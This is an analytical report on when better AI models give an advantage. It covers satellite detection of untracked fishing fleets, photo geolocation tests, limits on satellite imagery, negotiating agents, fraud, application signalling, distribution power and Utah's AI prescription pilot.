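Leaked documents are easier, because a reporter can check the model's description against the file. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies, contained 11.5 million documents, and more than 370 journalists spent about a year on them. At 1,000 tokens per document, reading them all would cost $690 with a model priced at six cents per million tokens, or $92,000 with Fable 5.2. A small newspaper could afford only the cheaper model for the full set, but it could then use Fable 5.2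 on the few thousand documents that looked interesting. Its reporters would still have to find out who was behind each company and ask them for comment.

### Fishing vessels that don't broadcast

Large ships have to broadcast their identity and position by radio. The non-profit Global Fishing Watch has used these signals to map fishing since 2012 but suspected it was missing many vessels, according to Mongabay's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing* (2024). To find them, it worked with several universities and the environmental group SkyTruth on a study published in *Nature* in January 2024.

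The researchers trained a kind of neural network also used in face recognition to find ships in satellite images. Many of the images came from radar, which works at night and through cloud. For each ship found, they checked whether any radio signal came from the same place at the same time. If none did, the ship was missing from public tracking. Another network estimated whether each ship was a fishing vessel.

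Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden* describes an analysis of 2 million gigabytes of images from 2017 to 2021. Earth.com's *Earth's oceans are filled with what scientists are calling "dark vessels"* gives the total as 67 million image tiles. A person who looked at each tile for ten seconds would need about 93 working years. The neural networks used in the analysis were over 97% accurate at detecting objects and 90% accurate at telling fishing vessels from others.

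About 75% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking. ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* notes that many of them may have been fishing legally, since the law doesn't require every boat to broadcast its position.

Software that is right 90% of the time is accurate enough for mapping fishing activity, but not for accusing individual vessels. Suppose it finds 1,000 vessels near a marine reserve, and 100 of them are fishing. If it correctly labels 90% of the fishing vessels and 90% of the others, it will label 180 vessels as fishing, and half of those labels will be wrong. Researchers who know the error rate can correct the total, but a coastguard can't tell from the labels which of the 180 vessels to pursue.

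Global Fishing Watch has since improved the map by adding ordinary optical images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. The group's *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring* reports that these images tripled its vessel detections, because radar had missed many boats. A better model could have added little to the radar results, since detection there was already over 97% accurate.

In an earlier investigation, Global Fishing Watch used radar and optical images to reveal around 900 vessels of Chinese origin fishing in North Korean waters, in violation of United Nations sanctions. National Fisherman's *A map to monitor dark fleets activity in coastal waters* describes this as the largest known case of illegal fishing by an industrial fleet in another country's waters. These waters are among the hardest places for a reporter to visit, but the researchers didn't need permission from North Korea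 or China.

### What a small state can do with such a map

The Pacific country of Kiribati has about 130,000 people and is responsible for roughly 3.4 million square kilometres of sea, slightly more than the area of India. A patrol boat that sails at 25 kilometres an hour day and night, with a crew that can see ships 20 kilometres away on either side, covers 24,000 square kilometres a day, so it would need nearly five months to search the whole area once. If a map shows where untracked vessels tend to gather, the crew can start there.

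Some governments also give Global Fishing Watch data from their own vessel monitoring systems, according to the organization's *Satellite Radar Imagery Helps Reveal the True Scale of Hidden Fishing*. When a government can identify more vessels this way, its patrols have fewer unexplained ones to investigate.

Small states can get more current information from a larger ally. Canada's Dark Vessel Detection programme, which began in 2021, gives Ecuador and Pacific island states satellite data on ships that have switched off their signals. These countries could hardly afford to collect such data themselves, so they depend on Canada to keep providing it. They still need a boat to stop a ship at sea, although they can refuse it entry to their ports without one.

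### Can AI tell where someone took a photo?

People who are good at locating photos work from small clues. In the game GeoGuessr, players guess the location of Google Street View images. Casapu, the world champion, told Georgia Tech that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country. He then narrows the location down by vegetation, landscape and architecture.

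In 2023, most AI tools were useless for working out where a photo was taken because they couldn't analyse images, according to an article republished by the investigative journalism network GIJN. By June 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini-high had beaten Google Lens, a standard image search tool, in Bellingcat's test on 25 holiday photos.

Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a second round that August, with 20 of the same photos. Google's AI Mode did best, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high. One photo showed a Ferris wheel behind the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Many of the older models had chosen Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, while the newest versions of GPT-5 chose France. OpenAI had also removed o4-mini-high, leaving investigators who relied on it with a worse tool.

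Models have become much better since then. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, tested a range of models on 52 harder photos that had never been online. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. The top models placed over half the photos within 25 kilometres, and several placed at least ten within one kilometre. Under some conditions they narrowed down the location faster than a person could, but none came close to finding the exact spot every time.

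Anthropic ran a much larger test, with 6,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr and no search tools. It also asked models to work out where 1,697 Twitter users lived from a week of their posts, this time with a search tool. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Median error, photos | Photos within 1 km | Median error, posts |
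|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

For comparison, the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 kilometres, though they use Street View images, which they can pan and move through.

The best model's median error in locating photos is about a tenth of Kimi K3's, so a stronger model still helps with this task. Anthropic attributes the progress to better vision and knowledge of the world. For example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 mistook it for a more famous one in New Zealand.

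The difference matters less to someone who only wants a suggestion to check. Out of 100 photos, Mythos Preview places about 24 within a kilometre of the right location and Kimi K3 about 17. With either model, a fact-checker has to compare all 100 suggestions with maps or satellite images, because she doesn't know which ones are right. She may not notice the difference between the models if she can spend a day on one important photo, but the better model would help if she had thousands of photos and little time.

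Median errors can also exaggerate the difference between models when there are few photos. Fact-checkers at the Chinese news site The Paper used free tools to locate ten photos in November 2026. ChatGPT's median error was 0.39 kilometres, Gemini's was 259 and DeepSeek's was 420. But ChatGPT placed seven photos within 25 kilometres, and the other two placed five each. The median of ten results is the average of the fifth and sixth best, so placing one more photo within 25 kilometres would have cut DeepSeek's median from 420 kilometres to 25 or less.

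These tools could search the web, which helps them identify a shop sign or a pier but can also lead a model to keep collecting evidence for the wrong place. Gemini placed a photo of a Los Angeles street in Japan, although the fact-checkers had rated that photo the easiest of the ten. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) reports that models are also less accurate in parts of the world poorly represented in their data. This is a particular problem for NGOs that work there.

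On the Twitter posts, all the models did about equally well, and another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, had a median error of 31 kilometres. This may be close to the best possible result, but Anthropic had restricted the searches and forbidden the models to identify users, which may have held the best ones back. An error of 31 kilometres is still small enough for some purposes, such as helping an Estonian ministry that suspects a supposed local voter of writing from St Petersburg, 300 kilometres from Tallinn. However, the test used ordinary Americans' posts from 2010, and a foreign agent would try harder to sound local.

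So AI has changed how investigators start a search more than how they finish it. In April 2025, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, compared the new models to an electric whisk, "just the same job done quicker" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Models have improved a lot since then, but Postma and Ramalho still want a person to confirm the location, because Bellingcat's reputation depends on being right.

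### When governments hold back images

Analysing satellite images requires access to the images as well as an adequate model. In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to some American commercial satellite images for several days while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. Ukraine could have run any open-weight model during the suspension, but it couldn't have replaced the satellites. 24 Канал's *ЗСУ отримують знімки від приватних супутників США* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by June 2026 private American companies were supplying images that reached Ukrainian soldiers' tablets.

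Journalists lost access to many satellite images of the Middle East in 2026. The American company Planet Labs restricted access in March, during the war with Iran, and restored it by July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), Ballinger, who uses satellite images to monitor conflicts, says companies give in to US government pressure because the government is their biggest customer.

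Free European satellite images also have limits. Williams (2026) found in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* that since 28 March the European Union had been delaying Sentinel images of Gaza and nearby areas by 24 hours without announcing it. In July, it imposed the same delay over the Gulf of Oman after the United States requested it. The EU told Bellingcat that the delay around Gaza was meant to reduce threats from the wider war, including Iran's attacks on its neighbours.

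A day's delay in getting an image does little harm to someone documenting destroyed houses, because the ruins will still be there. The delay slowed Bellingcat's checks on demolitions in Hebron in October but didn't prevent them. It matters much more for ships, because a vessel sailing at 20 kilometres an hour can be 480 kilometres away by the time the image appears.

Governments can also alter images. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of forest. Images from other providers showed the buildings. Investigators can only make such comparisons if several independent providers remain available, and they have to make them more often as synthetic images spread.

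Social media companies can close off data too. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that many journalists used to see what was spreading on Facebook.

### Do governments gain more?

Governments can use the same AI on the same public material, plus phone records, intercepted messages and their own satellite images. Anthropic argues that what protects many people from intelligence agencies is "not secrecy so much as cost", so the agencies with the largest backlogs may gain the most from cheap analysis.

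Suppose a model places an anonymous critic in an area with 1 million phones. A newspaper may be unable to narrow the search further, but police with phone company records can look for phones that were sending data each time the critic posted. If a new random 1% of phones is sending data at the time of each post, only about one innocent phone will match three posts by chance.

Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that all the surveillance cases Anthropic had found involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the newer Fable or Mythos ones. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it has seen some users of this kind move to open models.

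Journalists and NGOs start with much less capability than a large intelligence agency, so the same tools may make a bigger difference to them. They can also publish their evidence, while a government that reveals a secret source may lose it. When an NGO releases an image with its coordinates, anyone can repeat the analysis, including people who distrust the NGO. Governments are also reluctant to publish evidence against themselves. The United States has better satellites than any newspaper can use, but journalists and researchers still needed commercial images to show the damage from American missile strikes on schools and homes.

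## What happens when the other side also has AI?

A cheap model can usually handle a request for a $40 refund on a cracked kettle. Suppose a shop gets 1,000 such requests a month, and 20 of them are false. If the model catches 15 of those, the shop loses $200 on the other five. Then AI makes it easy to produce a convincing story and photo, 200 customers lie, and the model catches only half of them. The shop now loses $4,000 a month with the same model, because false claims are more common and harder to detect.

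The shop could buy a better model, which would help until dishonest customers got better ones too. It could also ask customers to send the kettle back. That annoys honest customers, but it works however good the photos are.

The shop is a gatekeeper, like a bank checking payments, an employer choosing among applicants or an editor choosing among papers. A gatekeeper can change what people have to do to get through. In a direct contest, such as a negotiation, a lawsuit or a stock trade, neither side can change the rules alone, so each has more reason to want the better model.

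### Beating a person and beating a better engine

Chess shows how much a lead is worth in a direct contest. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, predicts results from the difference between two ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as one and a draw as half. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Only the difference matters, so a beginner who is 100 points ahead of another beginner has the same advantage as a world-class program that is 100 points ahead of its rival. If both sides improve by 500 points, the expected result stays the same.

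In 2009, a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. That performance corresponded to a rating of 2898, slightly above the highest official rating any person has reached. Phones have been good enough to beat people ever since, and further progress has added little. By the formula, a program rated 3400 should score 96% against a person rated 2850, and one rated 3600 should score 99%. But if the two programs play each other, the stronger one should score 76%. (These figures are only illustrative, because people and programs mostly get their ratings from separate competitions.)

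The same skill is therefore threshold-limited against people and positional against other programs. Fogelson and colleagues point out that in several board games, programs' ratings have risen by about the same amount each time developers multiplied their training compute by a given factor. Suppose a tenfold increase adds 100 points. If two developers start level and one triples its spending every year while the other's stays the same, the first has about 59,000 times as much compute after ten years. Its program would then be 477 points ahead and should score 94% against the other's, although either program would easily beat any human.

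Even so, chess engines have not given rich players much advantage, because the strongest one, Stockfish, is free to download. Volunteers have donated more than 20,900 years of processor time to test improvements to it. A positional task doesn't favour the rich if the best tool is public. Open-weight language models, however, are about three months behind the best closed ones, so someone who relies on them in a direct contest may always be at a disadvantage.

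### What a weaker bargaining agent costs

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over real cars, houses and electronic devices. The buyer had a budget, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the test, was the buyer, sellers with weaker models got 7% to 14% less than a seller that also used DeepSeek-R1. When DeepSeek-R1 was the seller, buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more.

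A seller's profit falls by a much larger percentage than the price. If a dealer buys a car for $16,000 and would normally sell it for $20,000, selling it for 9.5% less (the average loss for the weaker sellers) cuts the profit from $4,000 to $2,100.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this in a market for real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then traded without consulting them. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead of Opus 4.5, its best at the time.

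For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

The people with the weaker agent hardly noticed their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. The bike's seller would normally see only one price, and $38 may seem fine to someone who doesn't know that another agent could have got $65. If people don't notice such losses, they won't complain or switch to a better agent.

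This was a small test among colleagues, and Anthropic earns more when customers choose Opus. But its results point in the same direction as those of the haggling experiment, which used other companies' models.

### Growing the pie and dividing it

A negotiation can also create value. If an employer cares most about the starting date and a candidate about the salary, both gain when each gives way on what matters less to them. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the possible joint gain negotiators achieved in a job negotiation used in business schools. Pairs of trained students achieved 87% and pairs of GPT-5 agents 96%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, achieved only 75%, but this rose to 86% when the researchers added software that tracked what the other side wanted and planned each round. The same software raised GPT-5's share by only one percentage point.

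The joint gain from a deal has a maximum, so beyond a certain level of ability, a better model adds little to the search for it. An ordinary model with good software can do this part of bargaining about as well as trained people. Having a better model than the other side matters only for how the gain is divided.

Weak models also make some mistakes that are easy to prevent. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), the weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest class never did. A company can block such deals with ordinary software that calculates the profit before the agent accepts.

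The strongest model doesn't always get the larger share, either. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between a buyer and a seller in a supply chain. The best model from Alibaba's Qwen family kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to leading models from other companies. The division depended most on how patient each agent was told to be, which explained 90% of the variation that the experiment could account for. Any company can tell its agent to be patient, though if both sides do, they may just take longer to agree.

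The evidence on instructions is mixed. In Anthropic's market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and others in which people wrote instructions for agents that bargained for them. The results varied more than when people bargained directly, so a person who writes poor instructions may lose more than one with a slightly worse model.

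A small model can also do well if its owner trains it for the job. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers based on Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and tested each in 1,152 negotiations. The seller with 12 billion parameters scored 0.60 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.50 for GPT-5.6-Terra in the same role. A seller with 4.5 billion effective parameters did about as well as the Claude and GPT models, and it runs on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, which a medium-sized company could afford.

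However, the buyers in this experiment never learned from their losses. The trained 12-billion-parameter seller usually opened by proposing most of the terms at once, and the final deals stayed fairly close to those proposals. A company that kept losing to this opening could train its own agent to resist it, and the seller would then need a new approach. One of the smallest sellers gained mainly against a buyer from the same model family as the buyers it had trained with, so it may have learned that family's weaknesses more than how to negotiate.

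### Fraud and fakes

In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The people on the call were deepfakes, realistic images, video or audio made with AI. The employee could have stopped the fraud without detection software by calling the real officer on a known number.

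Deepfake detectors do poorly on new fakes because they learn from older ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on material that people had shared online in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts.

Detecting AI-written text seems easier, at least for longer passages. Jabarian and Imas found in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that the best commercial detector made almost no mistakes on medium and long texts. But knowing that AI wrote a text is less useful once honest people also write with AI. For example, a bank wants to know whether a loan application is true, but honest applicants and fraudsters may both have used a chatbot.

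AI can also make fraud profitable when it rarely works. Suppose a scam brings in $2,000 from one target in 1,000, or $2 per target on average. If a person has to spend $5 worth of time on each target, the scam loses money. If AI cuts that cost to ten cents, the scam pays even after better defences reduce its success rate to one in 10,000, because it still brings in 20 cents per target. The fraudster needs only a cheap model whose messages some people believe, not the best model.

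### When a good application proves less

Employers often treat a carefully written application as a sign of a good worker. Suppose a quarter of applicants are strong, and 80% of the strong applicants and 20% of the others write a letter tailored to the job. An applicant with a tailored letter then has a 57% chance of being strong. If AI lets 95% of both groups write such a letter, the chance falls to 25%, the same as for an applicant picked at random.

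Something like this happened on the website Freelancer.com. Employers there valued tailored applications highly before language models became available, but not afterwards, Galdin and Silbert found in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025). Using a model of the market, they estimated that if written applications revealed nothing about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. AI that writes adequate letters for everyone would therefore help weak applicants and hurt strong ones, and employers would get less able workers.

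Scientific papers are going through a similar change. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about double the monthly number two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv announced that it would limit each submitter to two papers a month from October, as a stopgap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. Most researchers probably never posted more than two papers a month, so the limit can't do much about a rise in the number of people who submit.

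STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, went further. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its committee writes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions, makes them public under the authors' names, and requires an author to explain each paper in a video. Even so, its public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for earlier editions.

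STOC lets reviewers use AI to deal with the extra papers, but its new rules also rely on things that AI doesn't make easier to obtain, such as a person's reputation. A video is weaker evidence of understanding than answers to live questions, because an author can rehearse it. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal by theory faculty that hiring committees test how well candidates understand their papers and consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards.

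These measures may reduce some of the influence that cheap AI gives to more people. A researcher at a little-known university can now use AI to write a paper whose English is as good as anyone's. But if reviewers have too many papers to read and can see the authors' names, they may pay more attention to people they already know.

### Contests where ordinary AI stays good enough

Sometimes defence is easier than attack. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may consult engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes how its author won a North American tournament in 1996 with nine more wins than losses, when commercial programs were too weak to matter much. According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, players drew 75% of the games in the 25th world championship and 93% in the 30th.

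In the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, where players may use engines, only 17 of the 136 games had a winner, and the player who came last lost 13 of those. The other 16 players played 120 games against each other, and at most four had a winner. Someone who plays badly even with an engine can still lose, but among competent players, having a slightly better engine rarely wins games. This favours whoever only needs to avoid losing. The same may not be true in computer security, where finding a weakness and repairing it are different skills, and a new model may improve one more than the other.

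Rules can also limit the advantage of a better model. Suppose several agents bid for a used bike, and the highest bidder gets it but pays only the second-highest bid. If the bike is worth $60 to an agent's owner, the agent can do no better than bid $60. If it bids more, it might pay more than $60, and if it bids less, it might miss a chance to buy the bike for less than $60. A cheap model that understands its owner's instructions therefore does as well as the best one.

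*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that software standards help agents find services, pay for them and prove their identity, but there is no standard for allocating something that several agents want. It suggests that auctions could do this. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses other proposals, such as giving everyone a basic agent or letting agents deal only with agents of similar ability. But sellers with the best agents have little reason to accept any of these proposals, and whoever runs the auction gains power over both sides.

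In some disputes, the facts are so clear that skill in arguing makes little difference. If a customer has a dated receipt showing that a delivery came three weeks late, and the contract sets a penalty for each day, even a brilliant argument from the supplier probably won't help. But if the contract only promises delivery "within a reasonable time", the better argument may win.

Many tasks have no opponent who adapts. A health official who uses a translation model to look for signs of a disease in foreign newspapers has no such opponent unless someone, such as a government, wants to hide the outbreak. The government might make the reports vaguer, and then she may need a better model, or a doctor in the province whom she can phone.

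### How much a small lead wins

If a government promises a contract to whichever company's model scores highest on a test, a company with even a tiny lead wins the whole contract. Fogelson and colleagues use this example to show that a leader can win every prize even as its rivals narrow the gap. But winning often depends partly on luck, and then it matters how often the two sides compete.

Stockfish has won the last 12 seasons of the main championship for chess engines. In the latest final, it won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 against the runner-up. That is a score of 59%, or a lead of about 63 Elo points. At these rates, the runner-up has nearly a one in four chance of winning a single game, but if the games are independent, Stockfish has about a 99% chance of winning a 100-game match.

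A small lead is therefore worth most to those who compete many times, such as a trading firm or a large retailer. Someone who fights only one lawsuit may win with the weaker model. If a better agent gets a retailer 2% more per sale on $100 million of fridges a year, the retailer gains $2 million, while a customer who pays $1,000 for a fridge loses only about $20.

The customer can rent a better agent too. A negotiation in which the model reads 30,000 tokens and writes 3,000 costs about 36 cents at Fable 5.2's list price. That is well worth paying to save $20 on a fridge, but not to save 24 cents on a $12 lamp. If both sides rent the best model, neither gains an advantage, and both pay its developer. The weaker side is worse off mainly when it can't get the better model or doesn't realise it needs one.

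Sometimes a better agent makes little difference. A farmer who can sell his milk to only one dairy will probably have to accept a low price whichever model he uses. If a second dairy opens nearby, even a cheap agent can tell the first that he has another offer.

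## What limits an actor whose AI is already adequate?

Many companies, governments and campaigns with adequate AI are limited by a lack of something else, such as data, an audience or a licence. A farmer who can sell his milk to only one dairy, for example, needs a second buyer more than a better model.

David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, explains why inventors often earn less from an invention than companies that copy it. In 1973, the British company EMI introduced the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, in the United States. EMI lost the market lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the same year the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

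Competitors could study the scanner and copy its main features. Hospitals also needed training and repairs, because the scanner was more sophisticated than their usual equipment. EMI was slow to realise that hospitals needed this support, while General Electric and Technicare already had the staff and a reputation for good service.

Teece concludes that when an innovation is easy to copy, much of the profit goes to the owners of complementary assets, provided those assets are scarce. Many factories can make running shoes, so a factory owner can't demand much from a company with a new design. But selling pacemakers, which were easy to copy, required a specialised sales force, so the companies with the best access to one did well.

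Few inventions are easier to copy than an open-weight model. Suppose a medical service needs a model and a hospital's patient records. If the model's price falls from $1 million to $1,000, the number of companies that can offer the service rises from a few to hundreds, and they have to compete for the records. Kannegieter similarly expects that if models become commodities, value will move to the applications built on them and the hardware that runs them.

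However, cheap models lower the value of assets they replace. For example, they have made translators' skills less valuable, while making a foreign newspaper's archive more useful to people who can't read the language.

### A small audience and a large one

Suppose a campaign has an excellent chatbot that persuades 10 out of every 100 people to change sides, but it can reach only 10,000 people, so it changes 1,000 minds. Another campaign has a weaker chatbot that persuades 8 in 100 but reaches a million people, so it changes 80,000. The first campaign can't catch up by improving its model, because even a chatbot that persuaded everyone it reached would change only 10,000 minds. To match the second campaign with its current model, it would need to reach 800,000 people.

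This calculation assumes that people in both audiences are equally willing to talk to a chatbot. If only 1% of the million do, the large campaign has 10,000 conversations and changes 800 minds, fewer than the small campaign does. The calculation also assumes that every changed mind matters equally, but 1,000 voters in a close local election may matter more than 80,000 spread across a country. And if both campaigns can reach a million people, model quality becomes important again, because the better model changes 20,000 more minds.

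### Data that nobody else has

Governments hold a lot of data that companies can't collect themselves. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether access to this data helps companies develop products. They studied Chinese face recognition companies that won their first government contract from a public security agency. Some agencies were in prefectures with many high-resolution street cameras per resident, so their contractors could train software on much more video. The researchers compared these companies with contractors in prefectures that had fewer cameras, which let them separate the effect of the data from the money and connections that both groups gained from a police contract.

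Over the next three years, companies whose contracts were in the prefectures with more cameras released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, an increase of 20.2% relative to output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government. The same training can be useful for both kinds of product. For example, software trained to follow faces between street cameras can help a shop follow its customers.

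The companies with access to more data were older and had more money, but the two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. Adjusting for age, funding and earlier output barely changed the result. Still, the researchers inferred the amount of data from the number of cameras, and they counted products rather than measuring profits.

Face recognition companies needed huge collections of faces to train their software. Language models that people download today are already trained, so the data users lack is often more specific, such as a hospital's records. Whoever owns that data can still decide who benefits from it. A government can give data to a favoured company or refuse it to critics. Some governments have delayed or withheld satellite images that journalists use.

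### Who controls the default

A computer industry participant quoted by Teece said in 1986 that "the point of distribution is where the profit and the power are." Many computer and software companies were then struggling to get shelf space in shops. Phones, browsers and messaging apps now play a similar role to those shops.

In August 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts that made it the default on other companies' phones and browsers. Google paid $26.3 billion to be the default in 2021, and about half of American searches went through phones and browsers that the contracts covered. Bing handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only a small share elsewhere. Part of this difference is probably because people who prefer Google avoid Edge.

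In his September 2025 remedies decision, Judge Mehta let Google keep paying for placement but banned exclusive contracts, including for its AI app, Gemini. Rivals can therefore compete for the same placements if they have the money.

Apple's deals with Google suggest that an audience can be worth much more than a model. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in its Safari browser. In January 2026, the companies announced that Google's Gemini models would help power a new version of Apple's assistant, Siri, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. The deals aren't fully comparable, because Google earns advertising money from Safari searches. But although Apple had fallen behind in AI, it could still get a good model for about a twentieth of what Google had paid to reach Apple's customers.

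The owner of a platform can also exclude competitors. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of its messaging service WhatsApp to ban other companies' general-purpose chatbots starting 15 January 2026, while still allowing its own. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule.

OpenAI had no phone, browser or social network when it released ChatGPT in 2022, but hundreds of millions of people found it anyway. People will look for a product that does something new. They have less reason to look once the assistant on their phone is adequate, so a newcomer whose model is only as good as that assistant will probably find it harder to attract users than OpenAI did.

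### Why good models can bring little benefit

A company can have data, customers and a good model and still gain little because it hasn't changed how it works. To benefit from a major new technology, companies have to train workers and develop new procedures. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes how standard economic statistics mostly leave out these investments, even though they can be valuable for years.

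Suppose a company has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to $9 million. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even if the new procedures are worth $1 million. Two years later, the same 100 employees produce $12 million, so measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but part of the rise is a return on the earlier investment. A graph of the error in measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

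*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates these hidden investments from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the difference may reflect skills and procedures that don't appear in its accounts. The published version estimates that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once investments related to computer hardware and software were included. The effect of AI was still small but growing, according to the 2018 working paper. These estimates are uncertain because share prices can also be high when investors are too optimistic or a company has little competition.

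The delay is only partly a statistical error, because companies have to do this work before they benefit. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes software from the health records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. That made old cases easy to classify but gave no early warning, because treatment had begun by then. A better model trained on the same records could have relied on the same clue. Avoiding the mistake required someone who understood both the data and how doctors would use the software.

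### Permission to prescribe acne cream

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it has three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
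2. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.
3. In the third stage, doctors review a sample of the prescriptions each week.

The AI can only choose from approved treatments, all of them applied to the skin, and the pilot excludes children and people with severe acne.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. But a better model wouldn't let the company skip the first 100 patients, because review loosens in stages based on the number of patients, not test scores. Loosening it slowly makes sense because rare mistakes are easy to miss in a small group. If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, doctors would have only about a 10% chance of seeing one among the first 100 patients, and about 39% among 500.

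Utah used a similar approach in an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that doctors review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000.

Nolla's permission covers only the services in its proposal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to have the expertise and money to run the service responsibly, and bars it from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Few people could meet these conditions, even though anyone could download a model that recommends acne cream.

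Even Nolla may still need federal permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law and that the pilot raises the question of whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal approval.

Utah officials posted a draft law on 24 November that would set general rules for AI in medicine. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed clinician evaluating each output for the specific patient before that patient receives it. The draft would also make companies liable as healthcare providers, without protection from malpractice claims. This would give them a strong reason to prevent mistakes, but it would probably also favour large companies, which can more easily afford insurance and lawyers.

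### Running many copies

Two actors with the same model can differ greatly in how many copies their hardware can run. If the model takes a minute to examine a document, one copy would take about 694 days to examine a million of them, while 1,000 copies would take less than 17 hours. A newspaper that can run only one copy may finish its investigation long after the story stops mattering.

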